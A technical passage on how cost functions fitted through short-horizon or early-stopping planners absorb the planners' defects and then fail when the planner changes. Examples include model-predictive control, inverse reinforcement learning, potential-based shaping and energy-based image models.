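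Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a suitable change of cost can in principle offset any model error, under certain conditions. Their theorem allows for random dynamics and for discounting of future costs, but a version without either is easier to follow. Let V*(x) be the lowest total true cost that any behaviour can achieve from state x in the real system. Let Q*(x, u) be the total true cost of taking action u now and behaving optimally afterwards, so that Q*(x, u) = C(x, u) + V*(f(x, u)). The planner uses the wrong model f̂. Gros and Zanon give it V* as the terminal cost and replace the cost of each step with

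Ĉ(x, u) = Q*(x, u) − V*(f̂(x, u)) = C(x, u) + V*(f(x, u)) − V*(f̂(x, u)).

The last two terms compensate for the model's error by measuring how much worse the actual resulting state is than the one the model predicts. If the model is exact, they cancel and the true cost remains.

To see that this works, add up the modified cost along a predicted trajectory of K steps and include the terminal cost. Each V* subtracted at one step pairs up with the Q* of the next, and the total becomes

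Q*(x̂(0), u(0)) + Σ [Q*(x̂(k), u(k)) − V*(x̂(k))], summed over k = 1, …, K−1.

Each bracket is the extra cost of taking u(k) instead of the best action in the predicted state, so it is never negative, and zero for the best action. The planner can make every bracket zero whatever the first action was, so it only has to minimise the first term. The action that minimises Q* in the current state is by definition the best one in the real system, so the first action is right even if the model predicts the wrong states. It is also right for any horizon, even a single step, because the terminal cost already includes everything the planner leaves out.

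The drift example is a case of the theorem. Let C be zero during the step and V*(x) = (x − 1)² at the end. The planner's total is then V* at the real stopping position, which is 0.2 beyond the predicted position x̂. The total therefore equals (x̂ − 0.8)², which again gives the tuned target of 0.8. If the engineer corrects the model but leaves Ĉ as it was, the planner's total becomes 2(x − 1)² − (x − 1.2)², which is lowest at x = 0.8, as in the table.

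The theorem requires V* to stay finite, on average, at every state the model predicts under the optimal behaviour. Suppose the best way to drive in a crosswind is to steer into the wind. A model without wind may predict that this steering takes the car off the road, where the true cost is infinite, and the theorem then gives no guarantee. The planner must also find the exact minimum of its modified problem, so the result does not cover a local search that stops at a worse local minimum. Over an infinite horizon, the terminal cost becomes unnecessary if its discounted value along the model's predictions goes to zero, which is a kind of stability condition.

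The most restrictive condition is that the engineer's cost function must be able to represent Ĉ. Gros and Zanon acknowledge that no choice of parameters achieves this in most non-trivial practical cases. Computing Ĉ would also require V* and the real dynamics, and an engineer who had both could act optimally without the planner. *Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control*, by Bahari Kordabad, Zanon and Gros, extends the theorem to MPC that does not discount future costs, even where the real task does. In this version, the cost of each step must change even when the model is perfect, to make up for the missing discount. Computing these costs also requires V* and the real dynamics.

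In practice, Gros and Zanon start from an ordinary MPC controller and use reinforcement learning to adjust the parameters of its costs and constraints based on the real system's performance. This usually improves the controller but does not guarantee the best parameters. They also let the model's parameters change, but warn that fitting the model to data can worsen performance if the model has the wrong structure. The method is still in use, and its main drawback is the computation it requires. *Convergent NMPC-based Reinforcement Learning Using Deep Expected Sarsa* (2025) notes that the standard form of learning requires solving at least two constrained optimisation problems at every time step, and describes a variant in which a neural network replaces one of them.

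Compensation can also depend on where the planner's model is wrong. In two further experiments, Sorg and colleagues gave their bird a model that was wrong in one part of the grid. In one grid, the bird could not tell two dark squares apart. In the other, a fan blew it away from the worm. They added a penalty for actions whose results the model had recently predicted badly, and the bird learned to go around those areas. In the dark grid, it ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 with the true reward and 0.0903 for the best bird that avoids the dark squares. The reward tuned for the dark grid also worked in the windy one, where the bird ate 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0806 with a reward tuned there and 0.0335 with the true reward.

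That transfer is between environments, with the same planner. The form of the penalty suggests that it would also work with a better model, because the measured prediction errors average zero when the model is right. Most of the compensation would then disappear without retuning, whereas the fixed target of 0.8 would stay wrong until somebody changed it back.

### Tuning the weights of a simulated body

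Engineers now tune surrogate costs for much larger systems, such as the simulated human body with 206 joints and 700 muscles in *Motion Control of High-Dimensional Musculoskeletal Systems with Hierarchical Model-Based Planning* (Wei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025). In each round, the planner simulates 64 candidate postures over the next 0.3 seconds and combines the best of them into a target posture. A simpler controller then computes the muscle signals. The paper cites Jain and colleagues for the point that the best cost for a planner with such a short horizon may differ from the true cost. The planner uses the simulator itself as its model, so the model is exact, and any compensation must be for the short horizon or the small number of samples.

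Wei and colleagues tuned the weights with *Bayesian optimisation*, a search method that uses the results so far to choose the next weights to try. For a football kick, they scored each set of weights by the squared position errors of the body parts along a reference movement. The search improved the score substantially in 100 trials, which took about five hours. For walking, tuning raised the simulated person's speed from 0.79 to 1.24 metres per second. It also raised the speed of a simulated ostrich, which had started with the human weights, from 0.90 to 2.08 metres per second.

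The gain in walking speed is weak evidence that the new weights compensate for the planner's defects. The starting weights came from a hand-written cost that also rewards balance and posture and sets a target speed of 1 metre per second. The search aimed for higher speed, so it may have succeeded by giving less weight to the other aims. To show that the planner's defects were responsible, the researchers would have needed to run the same planner directly on the quantity they were scoring and find that it did worse.

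### From designed costs to fitted costs

Apart from the football kick, these studies search for the cost with which a limited planner performs best, whereas the fitting loop searches for the cost with which the planner's output comes closest to a demonstration. If the demonstrator behaves optimally and some θ makes the planner's rollouts match the demonstrations exactly, both searches would accept that θ, because it has zero mismatch and gives the lowest possible true cost from those starting states. The surrogates of Jain and colleagues show that reweighting a few ordinary driving features can bring a realistic planner much closer to good behaviour. A fitting loop with the same features and planner could reduce its mismatch in the same way, although none of these studies ran one.

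The two searches can give different answers when no θ reproduces the demonstration exactly. For example, two plans may each pass half a metre from the demonstrated path, one on the side nearer another car and the other on the empty side. The fitting loop would score them equally because their squared distances from the demonstration are the same, but a performance search would score the second much better because its true cost is much lower.

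The fitted target also depends on what the loop compares. In the drift example, a demonstrator who knows about the drift chooses u = 0.8 and stops at 1. If the loop compares actions, it fits a target of 0.8, the same as the performance search. If it compares the planner's predicted position with the demonstrator's real one, it fits the true target of 1, because the planner predicts that it will stop there. The vehicle then overshoots to 1.2 in practice. Jain and colleagues avoid this outcome by scoring real rollouts, which a loop that matches plans doesn't use.

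The performance search also starts with a known true cost. If an engineer in the simulated driving experiments replaced the five-step planner with a better one, they could discard the surrogate and return to the true cost. An engineer who learned the cost from demonstrations has only the fitted version, and must estimate the size of the compensation before subtracting it.

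## Short planning horizons

A planner with a short horizon leaves out every cost and benefit that falls after its last step. If the demonstrator took those later consequences into account, the fitting loop can match the demonstrations only by adding the consequences to the cost of the steps within the horizon. A planner with a longer horizon then counts them twice, once in the fitted cost of the early steps and once when it reaches the later steps.

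### A lane change counted two steps at a time

Suppose a lane change has a one-off cost of 3 and then saves g per step for ten steps, where g depends on the traffic. The demonstrator counts all ten steps, so changes lanes when 10g > 3, or g > 0.3. A planner with a two-step horizon counts only 2g of savings, so with the true cost it changes lanes only when g > 1.5. In most traffic it therefore stays behind the slower car, as in the short-horizon drive of Jain and colleagues.

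An engineer now fits the lane-change cost c through the two-step planner, using demonstrations with many values of g. The planner changes lanes when 2g is more than c, so with c = 0.6 it reproduces every choice. The error is zero on both the training data and the values of g that the engineer held out.

If the horizon grows to ten steps and c stays at 0.6, the planner changes lanes whenever g is above 0.06. At g = 0.1, it accepts an actual cost of 3 for a saving of 1. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the plan, so the engineer could equally have kept the lane-change cost at 3 and fitted a weight of 5 on the saving. That version makes the double counting easier to see, because the weight of 5 makes each of the two original steps stand in for five. With the same weight, a ten-step planner counts a total saving of 50g instead of 10g.

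The table shows the value of g above which each planner changes lanes. It also shows how much each planner's true cost per drive exceeds the demonstrator's on average, if g is spread evenly between 0 and 0.6.

| Horizon | Threshold, true cost (3) | Threshold, fitted cost (0.6) | Excess, true cost | Excess, fitted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
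| 6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.48 |

In this example, extending the horizon never makes the driving worse with the true cost, but always does with the fitted cost. The fitted cost still produces better driving than the true cost up to a horizon of five steps, and the ten-step planner with the fitted cost drives better than the two-step planner with the true cost. An engineer who compared only those two planners would conclude that the fitted cost and the longer horizon were both improvements.

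### Corrections that survive a longer horizon

Let n be the number of steps for which the saving will still last, and let the fast lane have a value of gn and the slow lane a value of 0. Adding the change in this value to the reward for each step gives the two-step planner credit for the eight steps it did not count, without counting anything twice. Changing lanes at the start then earns 10g − 3 immediately. Every later step earns the saving g but also loses g, because n has fallen by one. The total is 10g − 3 for any horizon from one step to ten, so the planner always changes lanes at the right threshold of g = 0.3.

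Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form of such a correction, now known as *potential-based shaping*. Choose any function φ of the state, called the *potential*, and replace the reward r with

r′(x, u, x′) = r(x, u, x′) + γφ(x′) − φ(x),

where x′ is the next state. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: the planner multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ. A low γ therefore works much like a short horizon. Over H steps the potentials cancel in pairs, as the changes in V did for the terminal cost, and the only leftover that depends on the plan is γᴴφ(x(H)). In an endless task with γ below 1 and a bounded φ, this term shrinks to nothing as H grows, and the optimal *policy*, the rule that assigns an action to each state, is the same as before. In a task that ends, the same holds if φ is zero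 at every possible end.

The lane-change cost of 0.6 breaks that last condition. It is equivalent to keeping the true cost of 3 and giving the fast lane a fixed potential of 2.4, which stays at 2.4 after the saving has run out. The planner's total cost is reduced by 2.4 when it changes lanes, and no later step adds that amount back.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change without this form, other than multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. More changes may be harmless in a given environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability* (2022) characterises the full set of them.

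For a planner with a short horizon, the remaining term γᴴφ(x(H)) acts as a terminal reward. It appears once whatever the horizon, and discounting shrinks it as the horizon grows. If an engineer can force the compensation into this form, a later change of horizon is therefore much less risky. Nothing in a fitting loop with a few driving features favors this form, since the loop stops at any cost function that makes the short-horizon planner match the demonstrations.

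### Planning one step ahead

With a horizon of one step, the planner simply takes the action with the highest fitted reward in the current state, and all the foresight has to be in the reward. For rewards instead of costs, V*(x) is the highest total that any behaviour can earn from state x, and the Q* of Gros and Zanon, called the *optimal action value*, is

Q*(x, u) = r(x, u) + γV*(x′),

If the next state is random, V*(x′) is an average. The *optimal advantage* is

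A*(x, u) = Q*(x, u) − V*(x).

It is zero for the best action and negative for any other, and its size is the total reward that the action gives up.

A one-step planner reproduces an optimal demonstrator with either Q* or A* as its cost function. The two differ only by V*(x), which is the same for every action in a given state, so the fitting loop may return Q*, A*, or A* plus any other function of the state.

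In a simple example, a car is one step from its parking space. Parking earns 10 and ends the task, and each step of waiting costs 1. The action value Q* is 10 for parking and 9 for waiting, and the advantage is 0 for parking and −1 for waiting. A one-step planner parks whether its reward is Q* or the advantage. A two-step planner that uses Q* gets 10 for parking at once and 9 + 10 = 19 for waiting a step and then parking, so it waits. It then replans from the same position after each step and never parks. With the advantage as its reward, a planner with a horizon of two or more steps parks immediately.

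The action value fails because it adds V*(x) at every step. A long-horizon planner can collect that amount again and again by remaining in a state from which success is near. Substituting the definition of Q* into that of A* shows why the advantage does not have this fault:

A*(x, u) = r(x, u) + γV*(x′) − V*(x).

Using the optimal advantage as the reward is potential-based shaping with V* as the potential. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves directly that the optimal policies stay the same. No advantage is above zero, so no plan can total more than zero. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero, so a plan of best actions reaches that limit, and no other plan does. The argument works for any discount factor.

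The advantage A* also does not represent how actions lead to new states, which limits its use. If the engineer stores A* as one number for each state and action, the planner will repeat the demonstrator's old decisions even after the environment has changed. For example, if another car blocks the exit beyond a junction, the turn towards that exit will still have an advantage of zero, which marks it as optimal. The engineer can avoid this by storing the reward r and the potential φ separately and computing φ(x′) from the state that the car would now reach, because potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics. However, this requires knowing r, which a one-step fit does not provide.

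### An advantage with small errors

Knox and colleagues arrived at the advantage function, A*, from human comparisons rather than demonstrations. A person compares two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and the engineer fits a function whose sum over each clip predicts the choice. Engineers usually treat this function as a reward. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, in which case the function approximates A*. A planner that sums it over many steps is then like a long-horizon planner whose cost was fitted one step at a time.

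An approximation of A* may have a nonzero maximum in some states. Suppose the fitted values in the parking example are 0.02 for parking and 0.01 for waiting. A one-step planner still parks, but one that adds up three or more steps waits, since three steps of waiting total 0.03.

In their main test, Knox and colleagues learned such functions in 90 grid worlds of at most ten squares each. They then gave the same learned function to a one-step planner and to one with a discount factor of 0.999. The two planners did equally well in 1,005 of the 1,080 runs. Knox and colleagues explain the 75 differences by *loops*, paths that return to the state where they began. If any loop has a positive total under the learned function, the long-horizon planner repeats it forever, even if it should finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the long-horizon planner heads for an exit, even when carrying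 on would be better. This explanation fitted 73 of the 75 cases, and in the other two both planners were close to optimal.

A computer generated the comparisons using the researchers' theory of human judgement, so these runs do not test the theory. They isolate the effect of changing the horizon, because everything else stayed the same. The small share of runs that showed a difference is weak evidence about larger tasks, which have many more loops.

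The error arises because the comparisons don't fully determine the function. Adding the same constant to every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the function fits the comparisons just as well, but a long-horizon planner then gets more for every step it continues. Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by including clips that continue past the end of the task, where every step earns zero. This moved the function's maximum in each state closer to zero, though not all the way.

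They also tried subtracting the maximum in each state directly, and the one-step and long-horizon planners then behaved identically in all 90 worlds. The same subtraction turns a fitted Q* into A*. Knox and colleagues advise against it for human comparisons because people may be judging accumulated reward, in which case the subtraction could change which policy is optimal.

Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models such as ChatGPT. Developers fit a reward to people's comparisons of single responses, then train the model to maximise the reward for each response separately. This amounts to a discount factor of zero, even though a conversation has many turns. Knox and colleagues find no published justification for ignoring later turns, which would be needed if the fitted function is a reward but not if it is an advantage, because the discount factor then makes no difference.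 Using the same function to plan over whole conversations would lengthen the horizon and could introduce an arbitrary preference for prolonging or ending them.

### From copying behaviour to inferring goals

*Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (MacGlashan and Littman, 2015) treats the planning horizon as a scale from copying behaviour to inferring goals. Its method fits a reward through a planner that looks h steps ahead. At h = 0, the planner only ranks the actions available in the current state, so the fitted reward resembles Q* and the method copies behaviour. At h = 1, the planner scores the state that each action leads to, and a reward shaped like V* is enough. As h grows, the planner computes more of the consequences, so the reward needs to encode fewer of them. With a large enough h, the best-fitting reward may be the one that the demonstrator was maximising.

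One of their three tests used a grid of 900 cells, some of them coloured. The true reward was 1 for the blue goal cell, −10 for cells of three obstacle colours and 0 elsewhere. The researchers fitted rewards to four demonstrated routes and tested these rewards from two new starting cells, and from an old starting cell with the goal moved. The table gives the number of obstacles hit, or "failed" if the route never reached the goal. The comparison method is a decision tree, which copies actions without planning.

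| Method | New start A | New start B | Moved goal | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1 | 4 | failed | 0.27 s |
| h = 0 | failed | failed | failed | 0.40 s |
| h = 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.83 s |
| h = 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 s |
| h = 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 s |

Planning even one step ahead was enough to reach a goal in a new place, which neither copying method managed. The perfect result at h = 45 is harder to attribute to the horizon, because the reward features also differed. At h = 45 the reward could depend only on the cell's colour, while at shorter horizons it could also depend on the distance to the nearest cell of each colour. The short planners needed these extra features for guidance, but the features also meant that a reward fitted to four routes could be wrong in more ways. With three test cases, the difference between h = 1 and h = 6 is only suggestive.

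A map of the fitted reward at h = 6 shows the compensation. The true reward jumps from 0 to 1 at the goal, but the fitted reward rises smoothly towards the goal over much of the grid, as the true V* does. This slope leads the planner to a goal more than six steps away. MacGlashan and Littman describe this as planning knowledge stored in the reward. They tested each reward with the horizon used to fit it. If the slope consists of positive rewards for being near the goal, a 45-step planner could collect more reward by circling near the goal than by reaching it, as with the car that never parks.

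Later work kept the short horizon mainly to reduce computation. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) learns a cost function for noisy, high-dimensional systems by matching the demonstrations one short segment at a time and then joining the results.

### When a shorter horizon fits better

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) found in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that fitting with a horizon shorter than the demonstrator's often reproduces the demonstrator's behavior better, especially when demonstrations are few. This conflicts with the points above, which suggest fitting with the longest practical horizon.

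Their explanation is overfitting. A few demonstrations show the right action in only some states, and the fitted reward has to supply the rest. With a high discount factor, the reward in one state can affect decisions far away, so many different policies are optimal for some reward, and a reward that fits the known states can go wrong elsewhere in many ways. A lower discount factor allows fewer policies. It also ignores more of the future, so the best choice should lie in between. Their theorem expresses this as a limit on the total reward lost in the worst starting state:

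loss ≤ [2R/(1 − γ̂)²] √(ln(|S||Π|/δ)/(2N)) + R(γ₀ − γ̂)/[(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)].

Here γ₀ is the demonstrator's discount factor and γ̂ the one used for fitting. R is the largest possible reward, N the number of demonstrated decisions, |S| the number of states and |Π| the number of policies that can be optimal at γ̂. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The first term is the error from overfitting, which grows with γ̂, and the second is the error from the shorter planning horizon, which vanishes when γ̂ reaches γ₀.

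The theorem is weaker support than it looks. Its overfitting term shrinks as the amount of data grows, but the detailed derivation in the appendix gives a term that grows with the data. The theorem's second term is also very loose. With γ₀ = 0.99, as in the main experiments, it exceeds half of the largest possible loss whenever γ̂ is below 0.98.

Xu and colleagues prove that only one policy is possible at γ̂ = 0 and that the number of possible policies grows as γ̂ increases, but they assume that the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed. Without that restriction, a one-step planner can reproduce any policy, because the engineer can give the desired action in each state the highest reward. Q* and A* work this way. A short horizon therefore guards against overfitting only if something else limits the reward.

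The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of grid world, with nine actions and a 10% chance of a random move:

- a 10 × 10 grid with four goal cells worth 1 each;
- a 15 × 15 grid with six such cells;
- a 10 × 10 grid with ten coloured objects, worth 3 or 1 depending on colour;
- a similar grid where the reward is 1 or −1 depending on the distances to objects of each colour.

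The experiments used ten worlds of each kind and varied the number of demonstrated decisions. One fitting method, based on linear programming, searches for a reward under which the demonstrated actions are better than the alternatives. The other, *maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, matches how often the demonstrator visits states with each feature. The demonstrator's discount factor was 0.99 in the tests of the first method, and its horizon was 20 steps in the tests of the second. The score was the number of states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the demonstrator's.

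The best discount factor was below 0.99, and the best horizon below 20 steps, in all four kinds of world and for every amount of data. With little data, the number of errors typically fell as the horizon grew, then rose steeply. The best horizon was long when demonstrations were very scarce, because only a long horizon could carry information to states nobody had demonstrated. It became shorter as the data increased, then lengthened again as the data became plentiful.

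With plentiful data, the linear-programming method made few errors even at the lowest discount factors, but the maximum-entropy method made many. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the methods represent the reward. The linear-programming method could set the reward separately for every state, so it could copy the demonstrator one decision at a time, while the maximum-entropy method had to build the reward from a few features, which were too rigid for this.

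For each horizon in the maximum-entropy experiments, the researchers collected new demonstrations of exactly that length from random starting points, keeping the total number of states the same across horizons. Shorter horizons therefore had more starting points, which may have improved their results. The linear-programming results do not have this possible confound.

Xu and colleagues always planned with the horizon they had used for fitting, so they never tested a reward fitted at a short horizon in a planner with the demonstrator's longer one. Their finding is therefore consistent with the lane-change example, where the fitted cost is also perfect for the two-step planner. They recommend learning the reward and the horizon together. To choose the horizon, they set aside a fifth of the demonstrations, tried 20 discount factors and kept the one with the fewest errors on that fifth. This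 did almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the demonstrator's policy. The method selects the reward and planner that work best together, and that reward may not be the one closest to the true reward.

One step in their proof shows how an engineer could change the horizon later without changing the behaviour. Suppose a reward r was fitted at discount factor γ, and V(x) is the highest total it allows from state x at that discount factor. For a planner with a larger discount factor γ′, the same policy stays optimal if the reward becomes

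r(x, u) − (1 − γ/γ′)V(x).

The subtracted part is the future value that the new planner would otherwise count twice. When γ = 0, V(x) is the highest reward in the state, and the formula reduces to the subtraction that turns Q* into A*. The correction requires computing V in every state, and it works only while the environment stays the same. It also gives the longer-horizon planner exactly the old policy, so the engineer avoids the damage but gets no benefit from the longer horizon.

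### Demonstrators with different horizons

A single demonstrator's choices fit more than one combination of reward and horizon. In the lane-change example, a cost of 3 with ten steps predicts the same choices as a cost of 0.6 with two steps. Data from people who share the same aims but look ahead by different amounts can rule out some of these combinations. Suppose one driver counts ten steps and changes lanes when g is above 0.3, while another counts five and changes when g is above 0.6. An engineer who knows both horizons infers a lane-change cost of 3 for each driver. If the engineer instead assumes two steps for both, the inferred costs are 0.6 and 1.2, which shows that the assumption is wrong because the drivers share the same aims.

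Some wrong assumptions pass this test. If the engineer assumes that one driver counts two steps and the other counts one, both drivers' decisions imply a cost of 0.6. Further decisions can expose the mistake. When the saving lasts only four steps, the driver who counts ten steps changes lanes when g is above 0.75, but the two-step planner with a cost of 0.6 still changes lanes when g is above 0.3.

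Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied the general problem, using discount factors instead of fixed horizons. They cite earlier proofs that two demonstrators with different, known discount factors can determine a shared reward up to an added constant. The result applies to demonstrators who choose somewhat randomly but favour better actions, so the probabilities of their choices show how much better one action is than another, as well as which is best. Each demonstrator supplies one equation for every state and action, and the unknowns are the reward in each state and each demonstrator's value function. The result also requires an environment in which these equations are independent enough to determine all the unknowns.

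Yao and colleagues show that if the discount factors are wrong, there may be no reward that fits, or exactly one reward may fit perfectly without being the true one. A perfect and unique fit therefore does not prove that the engineer has the right reward.

They checked how often each case occurs by trying every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. The first test was a small artificial task where demonstrators weigh the size of a reward against the chance of getting it. With two demonstrators, every pair of discount factors had a reward function that reproduced both policies exactly, and about 40% of these reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks. With three demonstrators, only the true discount factors had a reward function that fit. The same was true in two other tasks, one with a small reward nearby and a large one further off, and one with a large reward beside a cliff.

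These checks used the demonstrators' exact policies. With a limited number of demonstrations, an engineer can only estimate the choice probabilities and must accept an approximate match, so some wrong discount factors can no longer be ruled out. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that one of their two practical algorithms has this weakness. The other assumes that demonstrators always take the best action, and it does not guarantee the right answer even with exact policies. In the small artificial task, it estimated the three discount factors as about 0, 0.35 and 1, which were in the right order but did not match the true values. The reward it learned still transferred well to similar tasks, with an average error of 0.009, compared with 0.21 for the first algorithm.

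## Optimisers that stop early or settle in a local minimum

A planner that counts every step of the task still has to search for the plan with the lowest cost. It may stop before it reaches a minimum, or settle in one that is not the lowest. The fitted cost can absorb both errors. If the training planner stopped early, a planner that runs longer with that cost tends to go too far, even in situations the demonstrations covered. If the training planner settled in the wrong minimum, a better planner may do well in those situations but fail in new ones.

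### The slope that the loss leaves out

Engineers often differentiate through a planner by *unrolling* it: they fix the number of gradient steps, treat each step as one layer of a network, and apply the chain rule to the whole stack. Suppose the planner takes ten steps of size 0.1 from a starting plan u₀. Its output is

u₁₀ = u₀ − 0.1[C′(u₀) + C′(u₁) + … + C′(u₉)],

where C′ is the slope of the cost. The fitting loop compares u₁₀ with the demonstration ξ, so the training error is zero whenever the ten slopes average u₀ − ξ. The slope at u₁₀ itself does not appear in the sum. For an exact planner, a perfect match requires that slope to be zero, but here it can have any value.

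With u₀ = 0 and ξ = 1, the slopes have to average −1. The cost in the earlier ten-step example, with its minimum at 1.535, meets this condition, but so does the straight line C = −u, which has no minimum. With this second cost, five steps reach u = 0.5, ten reach 1 and twenty reach 2. An exact planner would keep increasing u until it hit a limit on the actions. Both costs have the same training error as a cost with its minimum in the right place.

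Amos and Yarats tested this on a problem small enough to plot in full, learning the function y = x sin(x) for x between 0 and 2π. A neural network assigned a cost, or *energy*, to every pair of x and y, and the prediction for a given x was the y where a search for the lowest energy ended. One model searched with ten unrolled gradient steps of size 0.1, starting from y = 0.

The other model used a differentiable version of the *cross-entropy method*. The ordinary method draws a batch of candidates from a bell curve, evaluates them, keeps the best few, and fits a new bell curve to those. After several rounds it returns the centre of the last curve. Keeping the best few has no useful derivative, because each candidate is either kept or dropped. Amos and Yarats replaced this step with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to the number of candidates to keep. A temperature setting controls how gradual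 the weights are, and as it approaches zero the method becomes the ordinary one. In the regression task, the search ran for ten rounds of 100 samples, with weights that added up to ten and a temperature of 1.

Both models reached the same training loss with quite different energy surfaces. The cross-entropy model had local minima around the correct values of y. The gradient-descent model had a surface that led from zero down to the correct value in ten steps, with no minimum there. When Amos and Yarats changed the number of steps at test time, the gradient-descent model's predictions quickly became unreasonable. At x = 4.9 the correct value is −4.8, so by the equation above the ten slopes must average 4.8. If the surface were a straight line there, twenty steps would reach −9.6, far outside the range of the data.

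A short calculation helps to explain why sampling left the minima in place. Suppose the ordinary cross-entropy method keeps the best tenth of its samples, and the energy is a plain downhill slope. The samples it keeps lie, on average, 1.75 standard deviations downhill of the centre, and they are only 0.41 times as spread out as the full batch. Each round therefore moves the search a shorter distance than the last, and it comes to rest about three of its original standard deviations from the start. The steepness makes no difference, because only the ranking of the samples counts. A model trained through gradient descent can reach any target by adjusting the slope, whereas this search generally needs a dip near the target. (The softened weights change these figures somewhat.)

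The calculation shows that a cost can adapt to this search too. If the demonstration lay exactly three standard deviations from the start, a cost that was a plain slope would lead the search to it, but a search with a wider starting curve would overshoot on the same cost. Amos and Yarats acknowledge that their method can over-fit to its own settings in similar but less obvious ways.

The experiment covers a single function of one variable, with three training runs for each model. But it is unusually well controlled, because the step-count test changes only the planner and keeps the fitted energy and the task fixed.

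### Image models trained with short chains

The same effect appears on a much larger scale in *energy-based models* of images. In these models a neural network gives each image x an energy U(x), and images with lower energy are more probable. To train the network, researchers draw samples from the current model, then lower the energy of real images and raise the energy of the samples until the two groups match on average. The usual sampler is *Langevin dynamics*, which repeats the step

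x ← x − (ε²/2)U′(x) + εz,

where z is random noise and ε sets the step size. This is gradient descent with added noise. In theory, the sampler should run until its samples follow the model's probabilities, but that takes too long, so researchers stop it after a fixed number of steps.

In *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) trained models with 5 to 100 sampling steps, always starting from random noise. With 100 steps, the sampler produced realistic faces and bedrooms. They also measured the average gradient size along the sampler's path for models trained on small photographs with different numbers of steps. The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

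| Steps in training | Average gradient | Steps × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.78 | 38.9 |
| 10 | 3.85 | 38.5 |
| 25 | 1.76 | 44.0 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 48.5 |
| 75 | 0.65 | 48.8 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 49.0 |

The number of steps rises twentyfold, but the product changes by only about a quarter. The network learns a steeper energy when the sampler has fewer steps, so the sampler covers roughly the same distance. The researchers also changed one other setting, adding more noise to the training images when there were fewer steps.

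A companion paper, *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues, 2019), explains why. It found that when the sampler has low noise and starts from random images, training adjusts the gradient until the average movement per step, times the number of steps, equals the average distance from a random image to a real one. The sampler then moves in almost a straight line. The condition on distance is the same as for the ten slopes, but in thousands of dimensions.

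When the sampler ran for much longer than it had in training, the images became oversaturated and unrealistic, with energies far below those of real photographs. Nijkamp and colleagues found this in every earlier model of this kind that they examined. In one test, they started long chains from real photographs of flowers, and the chains moved away to garish versions, so the real images were not at stable low points of the learned energy. A planner with a cost like this would move away from the demonstrated plan even if it started there.

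Training with more steps did not solve the problem by itself. With low noise, the outcome was much the same for any number of steps from 100 upwards, because a smaller gradient offset the extra steps. To learn an energy with realistic long-run samples, the researchers had to match the noise to the spread of the data and let the chains approach convergence during training. That took about 20,000 steps when the chains started from noise, or 500 when each chain continued from where it stopped in the previous round.

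Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues call their short chain "a wrong sampler of a wrong model", but they defend its use because, after training, its samples match the real images on the statistics that the model measures. They therefore keep the sampler and discard the energy as a description of the data. The energy still guides the sampler, but the sampler never reaches the distribution that the energy defines. They suggest that the scheme could extend to inverse optimal control. An engineer who used it there would have a planner that imitates the demonstrator and a cost that is useless to any other planner.

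The problem persists even though images have improved. *EBM Life Cycle* (2022) notes that long-run samples are still normally oversaturated unless training is careful, and that people sometimes mistake good images for evidence of a good probability model. Good imitation is equally weak evidence of a good cost function. The one limit of the parallel is that an exact sampler produces varied images rather than the single one with the lowest energy, but this matters little for the short chains, where the gradient outweighs the noise. In the image experiments of the companion paper, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues switched the noise off during non-convergent training, so the sampler was plain gradient descent.

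### A driving cost that kept working with more iterations

In a driving study by Huang and colleagues, by contrast, the fitted cost still did better than one the researchers had tuned by hand, even though the planner ran for more iterations in testing than in training. They trained it with only two iterations per plan, mainly for speed, and tested it with up to 50. Planning and prediction together took 0.012 seconds per example in training and 1.78 seconds in testing, although the tests also ran on slower hardware. Over 28,396 recorded frames, the planned positions were on average 1.583 metres from the human driver's with the fitted weights and 1.834 metres with the hand-tuned ones. In 100 simulated drives, the car crashed or left its route in 5 with the fitted weights and in 13 with the hand-tuned ones.

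The type of optimiser probably limited the damage. The planner uses the *Gauss-Newton method*, which applies to costs that are sums of squares. Each iteration replaces every feature with a straight-line approximation, solves the approximate problem exactly, and moves the plan a fraction α of the way to that solution. If the features were linear, each iteration would leave a fraction 1 − α of the distance to the best plan. Two training iterations with α = 0.4 would leave 0.6² = 36% of it, while 50 test iterations with α = 0.2 would leave almost none. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change these steps, so training cannot make up for too few iterations by making the cost steeper, as it does in the image models.

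The starting plan matters even more. A neural network proposes it, and that network is trained along with the cost. In the one-number problem with the right answer at 1, two Gauss-Newton iterations from a starting plan u₀ return

0.36u₀ + 0.64θ.

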